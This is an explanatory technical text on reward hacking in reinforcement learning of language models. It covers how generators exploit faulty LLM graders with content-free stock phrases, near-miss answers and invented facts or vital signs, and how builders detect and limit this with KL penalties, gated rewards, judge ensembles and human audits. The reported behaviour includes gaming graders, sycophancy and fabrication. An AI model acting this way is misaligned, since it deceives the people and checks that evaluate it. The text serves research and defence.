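Training raises the left side, and nothing in the reward determines which term on the right grows.

The switch can start with a few accidents on hard questions. Suppose the generator writes four responses to a question it cannot answer. Three are ordinary wrong answers and earn 0, and one is content-free and earns 1. The group's average is 0.25, so GRPO makes the content-free response more probable and the other three less probable. The generator uses the same parameters for all questions, so a habit learned on hard questions can spread to easy ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) argues that sharing parameters can suppress exploitation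 as well as amplify it.

### Random noise and systematic errors

Random grading errors do much less harm than systematic ones. Suppose a grader reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, whatever they look like. The difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so training needs more samples, but the generator can still raise its average reward only by being right more often. *Wrong the Same Way* cites an experiment in which training with up to 20% noise produced a final reward within one point of that from training without noise.

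Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random noise with systematic errors, which depend on what the response contains. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly, and planted one kind of error at a time in the checker:

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random noise | Slower progress, similar final level |
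| Rejecting right answers in one common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepting answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepting any response with a certain polite word | Stops improving too early |
| Accepting any response that names a certain programming language | Falls to nearly zero |

The generator opened its response with the polite word when that earned the reward, and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When using the programming language earned the reward, it began to write code and made up the output instead of doing the calculation. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, so the generator had nothing left to learn from.

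The false positive rate before training didn't predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low. In one comparison, a checker with errors on one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while a checker with errors on both sides, and therefore a higher error rate, only stopped progress early. The models were small and the errors were artificial, but the results show why a builder needs to know which wrong responses an evaluator accepts as well as how many.

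False rejections did less lasting damage because the generator could learn to avoid the rejected format. An evaluator that is too strict is therefore usually safer than one that is too lenient. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports this with a 4-billion-parameter generator that explains decisions made by rule-based programs. The generator trained on a faulty checker's scores, while an exact checker measured the true reward for every output. Training on one lenient checker reduced the true reward in every replication run, significantly in most of them, and a second did more damage.

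### A collapsed training run

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four responses to each, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the responses against reference answers. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, the trained generator gave the same stock opening phrase 94% of the time and almost never attempted an answer, but the grader still judged about 90% of its responses correct.

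They then submitted ten content-free responses to graders on five sets of questions, three of them mathematical. The correct verdict was always "no". The table gives the average false positive rate, the highest rate for any response on any dataset, and Cohen's kappa with human verdicts on 500 ordinary responses:

| Grader | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
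| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge (trained) | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| General-Verifier (trained) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Su and colleagues' grader (trained) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

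A grader's agreement with people is a poor predictor of this weakness. Su and colleagues' grader and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct have similar kappas, but one accepts about sixty times as many content-free responses as the other. The rates also vary by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of these responses on exam questions from many subjects and 28.2% on competition mathematics. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may have different rates.

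Larger graders were often more vulnerable. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest content-free responses, but it was useless as a grader, with a kappa of 0.10. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response.

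The results of removing the question from the prompt fit that explanation. Removing it cut the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. It also reduces accuracy whenever the question determines what counts as a complete answer, as with "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers".

Asking the grader to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. This lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 40.4%. It also requires five longer replies for each response.

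Blocking known phrases is not enough either. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary words for ones similar in meaning to the known phrases. GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases on half of the grade-school mathematics questions.

### Retraining the grader on empty responses

To repair the weakness, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from the 160,000 examples that Su and colleagues had used for their grader. They had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each question and kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task. They labelled each of these sentences as wrong, added them to the 160,000 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data.

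The new 7-billion-parameter grader accepted 0.1% of the content-free responses on average and 2.9% at worst. Its agreement with human graders was high (kappa 0.90), so it hadn't just learned to reject more responses. The 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse, accepting 0.8% on average and 5.4% at worst, with a kappa of 0.87.

The added sentences probably account for only a small part of the improvement over an untrained grader. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 12.6% of the content-free responses when prompted, and Su and colleagues had already reduced this to 1.1% by training the same model without the added sentences, though the trained graders also used a different prompt. The additions helped most in the worst case, cutting the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Su and colleagues' grader did not inherit the tendency to accept content-free responses from its labeller, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct,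 probably because few of its training responses were empty.

This repair needs only 20,000 short texts and one round of fine-tuning, with no new human labels. But the test used fixed responses, and a generator trained on the repaired grader could find other responses that fool it. The added examples all come from the start of a solution, and the researchers suggest also studying phrases from the end, such as remarks about checking the result.

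*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) is the closest test with a generator in training, though it used a different method. Li, Wu and Liu retrained a 30-billion-parameter judge on misleading responses they had found themselves. They saw no collapses in ten runs on each of two mathematics datasets, compared with five and three for the original judge. Ten runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as one in four. Retraining on bad examples can therefore protect a training run, but the evidence that Zhao and colleagues' graders do so is indirect.

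### Rule-based graders

A program that compares answers by fixed rules cannot accept an opening phrase as a solution. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-Based Verifiers* (Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares such programs with language models on mathematical questions. According to Egashira and colleagues' summary of the results, the language models graded a fixed set of answers more accurately but were easier to exploit, and generators trained with them as graders ended up worse. Yan and colleagues found that more accurate graders tend to train better generators. The two findings are compatible if accuracy helps only until the generator discovers a response that the grader wrongly accepts.

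Rule-based graders have gaps too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a program that generates suspicious responses and looks for cases where a grader and a stricter version of it disagree. Math-verify, a widely used mathematics checker, accepted incomplete answers. A stricter checker rejected them but also allowed fewer ways of writing an answer. This restriction is usually acceptable in training, provided the generator can learn the permitted form. In an evaluation of finished generators, it would mark correct answers in other forms as wrong.

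### Exploiting a reader

Readers can give too much weight to wording. Jia and Liang (2017) showed that adding a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it misled the SQuAD readers of the time. If the report on the Harbour Bridge also said "Repairs to the harbour tunnel will cost £9 million", such a reader might give that figure when asked about the bridge. Modern readers are much better, but Hsu and colleagues' misleading passages still affected the reader they used. A generator trained with such a reader can score higher by repeating the wording of likely questions, even without leaking answers.

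A reader's reward can also encourage a generator to make up facts, because leaving a fact out usually scores no better than getting it wrong. Suppose a captioner cannot determine the colour of a car, but its best guess is right 40% of the time. If the caption omits the colour, the reader picks one of four options at random and is right 25% of the time. Stating the guess as a fact therefore raises the average reward by 0.15.

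The builder can remove this incentive by adding the option "the text does not say" and scoring a right answer 1, that option 0 and a wrong answer −1. The guess now scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, and stating a guess raises the expected score only if it is right more than half the time. The rule requires a reader that reliably abstains when a fact is missing, and it makes captions more cautious about details that are uncertain but probably correct.

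### Gradual over-optimization

A generator can exploit an evaluator without using any trick. Suppose an evaluator's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. A response that scores two points above average can then be expected to be only one point above average in quality, since error accounts for the other point. If large errors are more common than large differences in quality, the highest scores will come mostly from errors.

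This is reward over-optimization, in which the evaluator's score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. The summarizer that raised its ROUGE-L score while its text became unreadable is an example. The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier paper measured how true reward deteriorates as a generator trains harder against a learned evaluator. The training score cannot show when quality starts to fall, so the builder also needs a held-out judge.

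### Limiting how far the generator moves

A KL penalty makes rare responses costly to adopt. *Wrong the Same Way* gives the form of the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r / β),

where π₀ is the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the generator from the first example has only two habits, and uses the same mixture of them on every question. It answers, for an average reward of 0.41, or writes a content-free response, for 0.67. It starts with one content-free response in 10,000. These are the shares that the formula predicts after training:

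| β | Content-free responses after training |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 100% |
| 0.03 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |

A modest change in β separates a collapse from a minor fault. The right value depends on the evaluator's weakness and on how often the generator already shows the habit, and the builder usually knows neither in advance. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which was evidently too weak. (They also rescaled the rewards, so the table doesn't apply to it exactly.)

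A β of 0.05 holds back real improvements just as much, since it would also keep a rare but better way of answering at 1.8% if it earned the same 0.67. A KL limit is easy to add and needs no labels, but it only slows exploitation and doesn't fix the evaluator's error.

### Combining rewards

Another approach is to add terms for the qualities that the main reward misses. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, do this for multiple-choice questions in medicine. Their generator is supposed to reason in a marked block and then give its answer. It could earn the reward by putting the bare answer in that block, or by reasoning outside it. They therefore use

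R = w₁ × correctness − w₂ × early answer − w₃ × wrong structure,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. The second term measures how closely the reasoning block resembles stock phrases that state an answer, and applies only above a threshold. The third is a fixed deduction for too much text before the block. They report better-formatted reasoning, less exploitation and good accuracy.

Such penalties cover only tricks that the builder has already seen, and a generator may find ways around them, such as padding a bare answer with vague sentences until the resemblance falls below the threshold. A penalty can also be too small. If a correct response that breaks the rules loses 0.3 of its reward of 1, it still receives more than a wrong answer that follows them.

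Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether more terms help. Their generators received a picture and a question and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model judged how often the responses exploited the reward. These are the results for a 2-billion-parameter generator:

| Reward | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
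|---|---|---|
| Form of the response, with a bias towards refusal | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| With keywords from a reference answer added | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| With keywords for visual evidence added as well | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Comparing responses with a reference answer helped a great deal, but the second keyword check made the problem worse. A generator can pass such a check by mentioning objects without using the picture. In a separate experiment on charts, a judging model that checked the evidence by meaning reduced exploitation, but this required running another large model during training.

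A larger generator helped but didn't solve the problem. With 32 billion parameters, the rate in clear cases was still 18.3% with the first reward and 11.9% with the second. These rates come from a model's judgments, so the differences between rewards are more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Making other rewards depend on a correct answer

A combined reward can let a high score on one term make up for failure on another. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, prevent this by giving credit for reasoning only when the final answer is correct. They turn texts on agriculture, law and medicine into fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers a program can check. A judging model then compares the generator's reasoning with a checklist for that question. The reward is

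R = format + answer + [answer correct] × p,

where the format term is at most 0.75, the answer term is 6 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the bracket is 1 or 0, and p is the share of the checklist that the reasoning meets.

Persuasive reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can earn at most 0.75 points. The judging model controls at most one point out of a maximum of 7.75, and only after an independent check, so a generator gains little by exploiting it. In the earlier example, where the grader wrongly accepted content-free responses, that check would have to be a rule or a more reliable grader, because the same faulty grader would let those responses pass.

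Gating loses information on hard questions, because when every sampled answer is wrong, the generator learns nothing about which attempt had the best reasoning. The method also needs questions with short, checkable answers, and a lucky guess still passes the gate. Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 78.1% on agricultural benchmarks, compared with 74.9% for the best competing method. That comparison covers the whole system, including its new training questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. The argument for gating is therefore mainly logical, and it is strong where answers can be checked reliably.

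### Using several evaluators

A builder can also require two graders to agree before giving a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 12.6% of Zhao and colleagues' content-free responses, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. If their errors were independent, 1.8% of the responses would pass both graders. If GPT-4o accepted every response that Qwen accepted, 12.6% would pass both, the same as with Qwen alone.

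Some pairs of graders are poor even if the sets of responses they accept overlap as little as possible. LLaMA3-70B-Instruct accepted 80.6% of the responses and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 66.8%, so at least 47.4% must have passed both graders, although different companies developed them. A builder should therefore measure how often two graders make the same mistake instead of assuming that different model families have different weaknesses.

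Dandapanthula and colleagues cite two 2024 studies on combining evaluators. According to the studies' titles, ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization" (Coste and colleagues) but "do not eliminate reward hacking" (Eisenstein and colleagues). Each extra grader adds computation for every response, and requiring graders to agree rejects more right answers. Two graders that each accept 95% of right answers may jointly accept as few as 90%.

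### Retraining during the run

The usual defence against over-optimization is to update the evaluator as the generator changes. People label the current generator's outputs, the builder retrains the evaluator on these labels, and the generator's training continues. Retraining targets the generator's current responses, but Dandapanthula and colleagues point out that every round needs new labels and another training run. Scores from different rounds also can't be compared, so the builder has to freeze each version of the evaluator and rescore earlier outputs with the latest one.

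The labels must come from outside the system. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that generated responses, graded them, and trained on its own grades. It could raise its reward by writing better responses or by grading more leniently, and it drifted towards accepting everything. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The method needs extra measures to stay stable.

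### Labelling the outputs that training will favour

If a builder can afford only a few expert labels, the choice of outputs to label matters a great deal. Ordinary outputs rarely include the ones that the evaluator overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which looks for those outputs before the final training run:

1. Train a copy of the generator on the current, faulty evaluator.
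2. Sample outputs from this copy, and keep its less common outputs more often than its common ones.
3. Have experts label the outputs that remain.
4. Correct the evaluator using these labels.
5. Train the original generator on the corrected evaluator.

The probability of choosing an output x for labelling is

ρ*(x) ∝ max π_f(x),

where the maximum runs over every scoring function f within a set distance of the evaluator, and π_f is the generator that training on f would produce. An output therefore gets a high probability if any plausible correction of the evaluator could make it common.

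The researchers tested the method on medical notes that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote from conversations between doctors and patients. The judging model rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing just eight labelled notes. These are the results after 128 training updates:

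| Generator | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The eight envelope samples prevented the damage, but quality barely rose above its starting level. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the labels and quality scores instead of physicians, so the result also depends on its judgment.

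A second experiment used 58 trivia questions in which the user states a belief in a wrong answer. The generator initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimizing it for a judge that rewards agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels from ordinary outputs left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. Using 256 envelope labels instead lowered the error rate to 2.1%. The generator could choose only between two answers, which let the researchers calculate the effect of training exactly. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of label choice but doesn't show how well the method works on ordinary text.

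The method requires an extra training run and some expert labels. It also assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the evaluator's scores, which the researchers say is usually impossible to verify. In a simpler version, experts label whatever the sacrificed copy writes, without the sampling formula. The researchers found that this isn't enough when the evaluator overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts, presumably because the copy settles on the most overrated kind and the others go undetected.

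## Testing whether a gain is real

A rising training score cannot distinguish better text from a better-exploited evaluator, so the builder needs evidence that played no part in training. Five checks supply it, and it makes sense to run the cheapest first:

| Check | Explanation that becomes unlikely if the gain survives | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Another evaluator of the same family | A trick that works only on the training evaluator | Weaknesses common to the family |
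| An evaluator of a different family | A weakness peculiar to one family | Errors that most language models make |
| Unseen questions | Text tailored to the training questions | Matters that no question covers |
| People who don't know which system wrote the text | Text that impresses only models | False claims that people also believe |
| A separate check of truth | A gain that rests on false statements | Claims that the check leaves out, and errors in its evidence |

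Each check compares the trained generator with its starting version on the same inputs. If the gain disappears in one check, the builder should find out why before running the next.

### Evaluators of the same family

The first check replaces the evaluator with another model and keeps the prompt and questions the same. Rainier passed a check of this kind, since its statements also helped UnifiedQA models of other sizes. The more a gain shrinks with a related model, the more of it is explained by quirks of the training evaluator. If a gain of eight points shrinks to one, for example, those quirks explain most of it.

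When the judge is related to the generator, a bad result is more convincing than a good one, because similarities between the two models would probably inflate the scores. Yao and colleagues, in their experiments on refusing risky questions, trained generators on rule-based rewards and used a much larger model from the same Qwen family only for evaluation. As the 2-billion-parameter generator's reward rose, the judge's quality score for it fell to 0.98 points below the starting model's, on a scale from 0 to 10.

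Yao and colleagues also calculate a newly rewarded failure rate, the share of exploitative responses among those that earn more reward than the starting model's response to the same input. Suppose 250 of 1,000 responses exploit the reward, and 160 of them are among the 400 responses whose reward went up. The overall rate is 25%, but the newly rewarded failure rate is 40%, so exploitation is concentrated where the reward rose. The overall rate cannot show this, because the starting model may already have had the same faults. They found this pattern with several combinations of reward and model size.

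### Text chosen to convince one judge

Perez and colleagues tested how far text chosen to convince one judge also convinces others. They used two sets of English reading exams for Chinese students: RACE, with four options per question, and DREAM, with dialogues and three options per question. For every option, right or wrong, a program called an agent picked the passage sentence that would most convince the judge, a frozen QA model, of that option. The judge then read this sentence instead of the passage. Agents could only quote, so every sentence would have passed a consistency check against the passage.

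Search agents tried each sentence on the judge and kept the one with the largest effect. Learned agents were BERT models trained to predict the effect, so they didn't have to query the judge when choosing. People then answered 100 questions from each dataset with one sentence in front of them, and each pairing of a question and an option received five answers. On RACE, they chose the agent's option this often:

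| Sentence shown | All options | Right option | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Found by searching BERT-base | 38.4% | 68.4% | 28.4% |
| Found by searching BERT-large | 40.1% | 71.0% | 29.9% |
| Chosen by the best learned agent | 42.0% | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Chosen by people | 41.6% | 75.1% | 30.4% |

The 25.0% follows from the design, because the agents defended all four options equally often. Sentences chosen by the best learned agent convinced people about as often as sentences that other people had picked to be convincing. Other QA models chose the options defended by the two best learned agents more than 46% of the time. Text selected to convince one frozen model can therefore keep much of its effect on other models and on people.

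Some of the effect did not transfer. Every agent convinced its target judge more often than it convinced any other model. On RACE, the agent that searched BERT-base directly also convinced people less often than any of the three learned agents that predicted BERT-base did. Perez and colleagues suggest that a full search finds sentences that sway the judge for no good reason, and that a learned agent misses these because they are hard to predict. For a question about a former name of the Yueyang Tower, search found sentences that made the judge choose "Xianmei Tower" and "Sanzui Tower", although the passage uses those names only for pavilions.

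A generator in reinforcement learning resembles the search agent, since it repeatedly tries its text on the evaluator. But the evidence that direct search transfers less well is weak. The gap on RACE was 3.6 points, and on DREAM search did as well as the best learned agent (50.5% against 50.0%). The researchers note that DREAM has 14 times less training data for the learned agents.

Transfer does not establish truth, because a sentence can also persuade people to choose a wrong option. One sentence from the best learned agent raised the rate at which people did so from 15.8% to 31.1%. A model's high confidence does not establish truth either. For one DREAM question, BERT-large was more than 99% confident in each of the three options, depending on which sentence it had read.

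Showing the evidence for rival answers together reduces the problem. When people saw the sentences for all the options of a RACE question together, they answered up to 73.2% correctly, compared with 52.5% without the passage and 82.3% with all of it. A BERT judge trained on short passages also did better with this arrangement. It answered 44.1% of questions about long passages correctly when it read them in full, and up to 50.2% when it read only sentences from competing agents. A builder can test a persuasive text the same way, by giving the reader an equally persuasive text for another answer.

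### Errors that judges share

An evaluator from another company is a weaker check than it would be if different models made unrelated mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Tempting options and faulty answer keys may account for part of this. Pairs of models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

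Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how much independent evidence a group of judges provides. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their effective number is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Five small open models, each with two different prompts, were used to choose the better of two responses. The errors of these ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

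Correlated errors between the training grader and a held-out judge make the held-out judge a much weaker check. Suppose each accepts 5% of bad responses. If their errors were independent, the held-out judge would accept 5% of the bad responses that had fooled the grader. With a correlation of 0.56, it would accept 58% of them (0.05 + 0.56 × 0.95).

Mixing strong and weak models makes a group's errors more varied but doesn't always improve its verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own.

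A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three ordinary language models with two models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. When the first of these two models was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the second, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On criteria with several levels, the judges also agreed with one another more than with human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noisy labels could produce this last pattern, but it still means that agreement among models can't replace a comparison with people.

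Judges' favouritism towards models from their own family may be a smaller problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, measured whether Claude and GPT judges were more lenient towards agents from their own families. The estimated effects were under one point for Claude and 2.5 points for GPT, and both intervals included zero. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models, especially related ones, but their study used the judge's own answers as the answer key. A trustworthy reference answer removes that source of error.

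### Unseen questions

Testing on new questions from the same question writer can show only that the gain doesn't depend on the particular training questions. A second test set should therefore come from people, or from another model with different instructions. The builder also has to measure the answer-only baseline again, because the new questions may be easier to guess.

Suppose the trained generator gains eight points on the training questions, seven on new questions from the same question writer, and one on questions that people wrote. The generator has learned what that question writer tends to ask, but its texts are hardly more useful for anything else.

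Hidden questions can have the same gaps as the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, checks programs with tests hidden from the model being evaluated. In three cases, the tests covered such a narrow range that a Claude model passed both the visible and the hidden ones with a rule of thumb that didn't solve the general problem.

### People who don't know the source

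Raters may favour text they know comes from the trained generator, so the builder should remove any labels and shuffle that text with text from the generator's starting version and from human writers. Hase and colleagues found that text which gives away the answer tends to get higher overall ratings, so raters should answer specific questions instead, such as whether the text gives a reason for the answer.

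The number of texts depends on the size of the gain. If people find a share p₁ of the old system's texts acceptable and p₂ of the new one's, the number needed from each system is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

| Acceptable texts, old → new | Texts per system |
|---|---|
| 60% → 70% | about 350 |
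| 60% → 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% → 62% | about 9,300 |

If both systems write about the same inputs, the study can be smaller. Suppose that for 15% of inputs only the new system's text is acceptable, and for 5% only the old system's is. The gain is again ten points, but about 155 inputs are enough.

Adding texts helps more than adding raters for each text. Under the formula, detecting the 3.6-point gap between the two BERT-base agents on RACE requires about 2,900 independent answers per agent. Perez and colleagues collected 2,000, in groups of five about the same question and sentence. If answers within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of judges would count each group as 1.7 independent answers, and the 2,000 as only about 670. Comparing the agents on the same questions recovers some of the lost precision.

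A significance test on model judges' votes should account for several votes coming from the same response pair. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 response pairs, each with votes from ten judges. For one kind of question, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 28% of the samples where a test with one observation per pair did not.

Human labels also allow the builder to correct a model judge's score on a larger set, an approach that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of right answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones, and p is the share it accepts overall, the corrected accuracy is

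θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using the same correction for two generators if the judge treats them differently. Suppose both generators are right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from either. It rejects 80% of the old generator's wrong answers but only 60% of the new one's, because the new generator has learned to exploit a weakness in the judge. The judge's scores are then 62% and 70%, a false gain of eight points. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on the old generator gives 60% and 71%, which increases the false gain to eleven points. A sound correction therefore requires human labels for outputs from both generators. In a real comparison on biology questions, Fiedler found that a shared correction favoured the wrong model with apparent confidence.

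### Truth and valid reasons

The invented statement that bats hunt with radar could pass all the earlier checks, because any reader may connect radar with echoes. To find such errors, someone who hasn't seen the reward or the intended answer has to compare each claim with reliable documents or ask an expert. A language model can do the first pass, but people should check a sample of the claims it approves as well as those it rejects.

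This check is still needed when the final answer is correct. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people examined the reasoning behind 117 correct answers to olympiad mathematics problems and found it sound in only 49.6% of them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports illogical shortcuts in correct answers, less often from models trained to reason at length than from ordinary models. The difference between the two types of model was 17.1 points with one Claude model as judge and 18.7 with a newer one. Because both judges are Claude models, an error they share could affect both figures.

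In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers that a model had reached by guessing or searching instead of by the derivation the problem was meant to test. One problem gave the product of six consecutive primes and asked for the primes. The model estimated their size and tried nearby numbers until the product matched. Someone who only wants the primes can accept this answer, because multiplying them proves it correct. The search is a fault only if the score is meant to measure whether the model can derive the answer by number theory.

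A panel of models judged that 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's correct answers were shortcuts of this kind, compared with 44.1% of GPT-4.1's. Nine other models fell in between. Across all solutions, right or wrong, the shortcut rate rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on the hardest set. When the researchers told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instruction. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

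Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the cases that experts had identified without seeing its verdicts, and wrongly flagged 17% of sound solutions. But with those error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever their true share was below about 30%. Its false alarms must be rarer on easy problems, where it flagged only 2.2% of solutions. The increase in shortcuts with difficulty is therefore more reliable than the claim that every figure is an underestimate.

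### What a clean audit proves

An audit of the training evaluator tests whether the evaluator accepts bad responses. Suppose it accepts none of 300 empty responses. If its true acceptance rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the audit shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A generator that writes a million empty responses could still collect up to about 10,000 undeserved rewards.

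With no acceptances in n trials, the upper limit on the acceptance rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. The trials also have to resemble what the generator may write, since 300 tests of one stock phrase provide little evidence about another.

How often the generator writes such responses also matters. If one response in a thousand is empty, a million responses include 1,000 empty ones, and an evaluator that accepts 1% of those rewards only ten. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often a pattern appears by the evaluator's false positive rate on it to predict which weakness a generator will exploit first. This prediction was right in all 12 of the main training runs that ended in exploitation, while the false positive rate alone was right in six. Exploitation began after a pattern had earned between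 234 and 804 rewards, so ten rewards would probably be harmless, but 10,000 would not.

Those thresholds come from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator that the researchers deliberately taught the suspicious patterns, then trained without a KL penalty. Other systems will have different thresholds, but any builder can sample the starting generator and multiply the same two rates. Builders have to repeat the sampling during training because each undeserved reward makes the pattern more common. Among the four graders in the main comparison, those with higher ordinary accuracy were, if anything, exploited more.

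### What to disclose

A published gain should come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement. The example entries are invented:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator version | Exact model and parameters, sampling settings, and any change during the project | Open 7-billion-parameter reader, release of 3 March, temperature 0, unchanged |
| Prompt | Full wording, order of options, and how a program extracts the verdict | Prompt attached; options shuffled; 0.4% of replies unreadable and reported separately |
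| Answer-only baseline | Accuracy without the text, for each reader and question set | 31% without text, 64% with the starting generator's text, 72% with the trained one's |
| False positive tests | Kinds of bad response, trials and acceptances for each | Empty: 0 of 300, so up to 1%; two candidate answers: 12 of 300, or 4% |
| Held-out results | Every check, including failures, with the number of texts and an interval | Same family +7 points, other family +5, questions written by people +1 |
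| Human labels | Who labelled what, whether they knew the source, and the judge's error rates for each generator | 400 texts per system, source hidden, two raters per text |

Confidence intervals should cover the uncertainty in both the human labels and the test texts, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends. Builders should also publish the generated texts with the evaluator's verdicts, so that others can score the same texts with a new evaluator if a company withdraws the original model.
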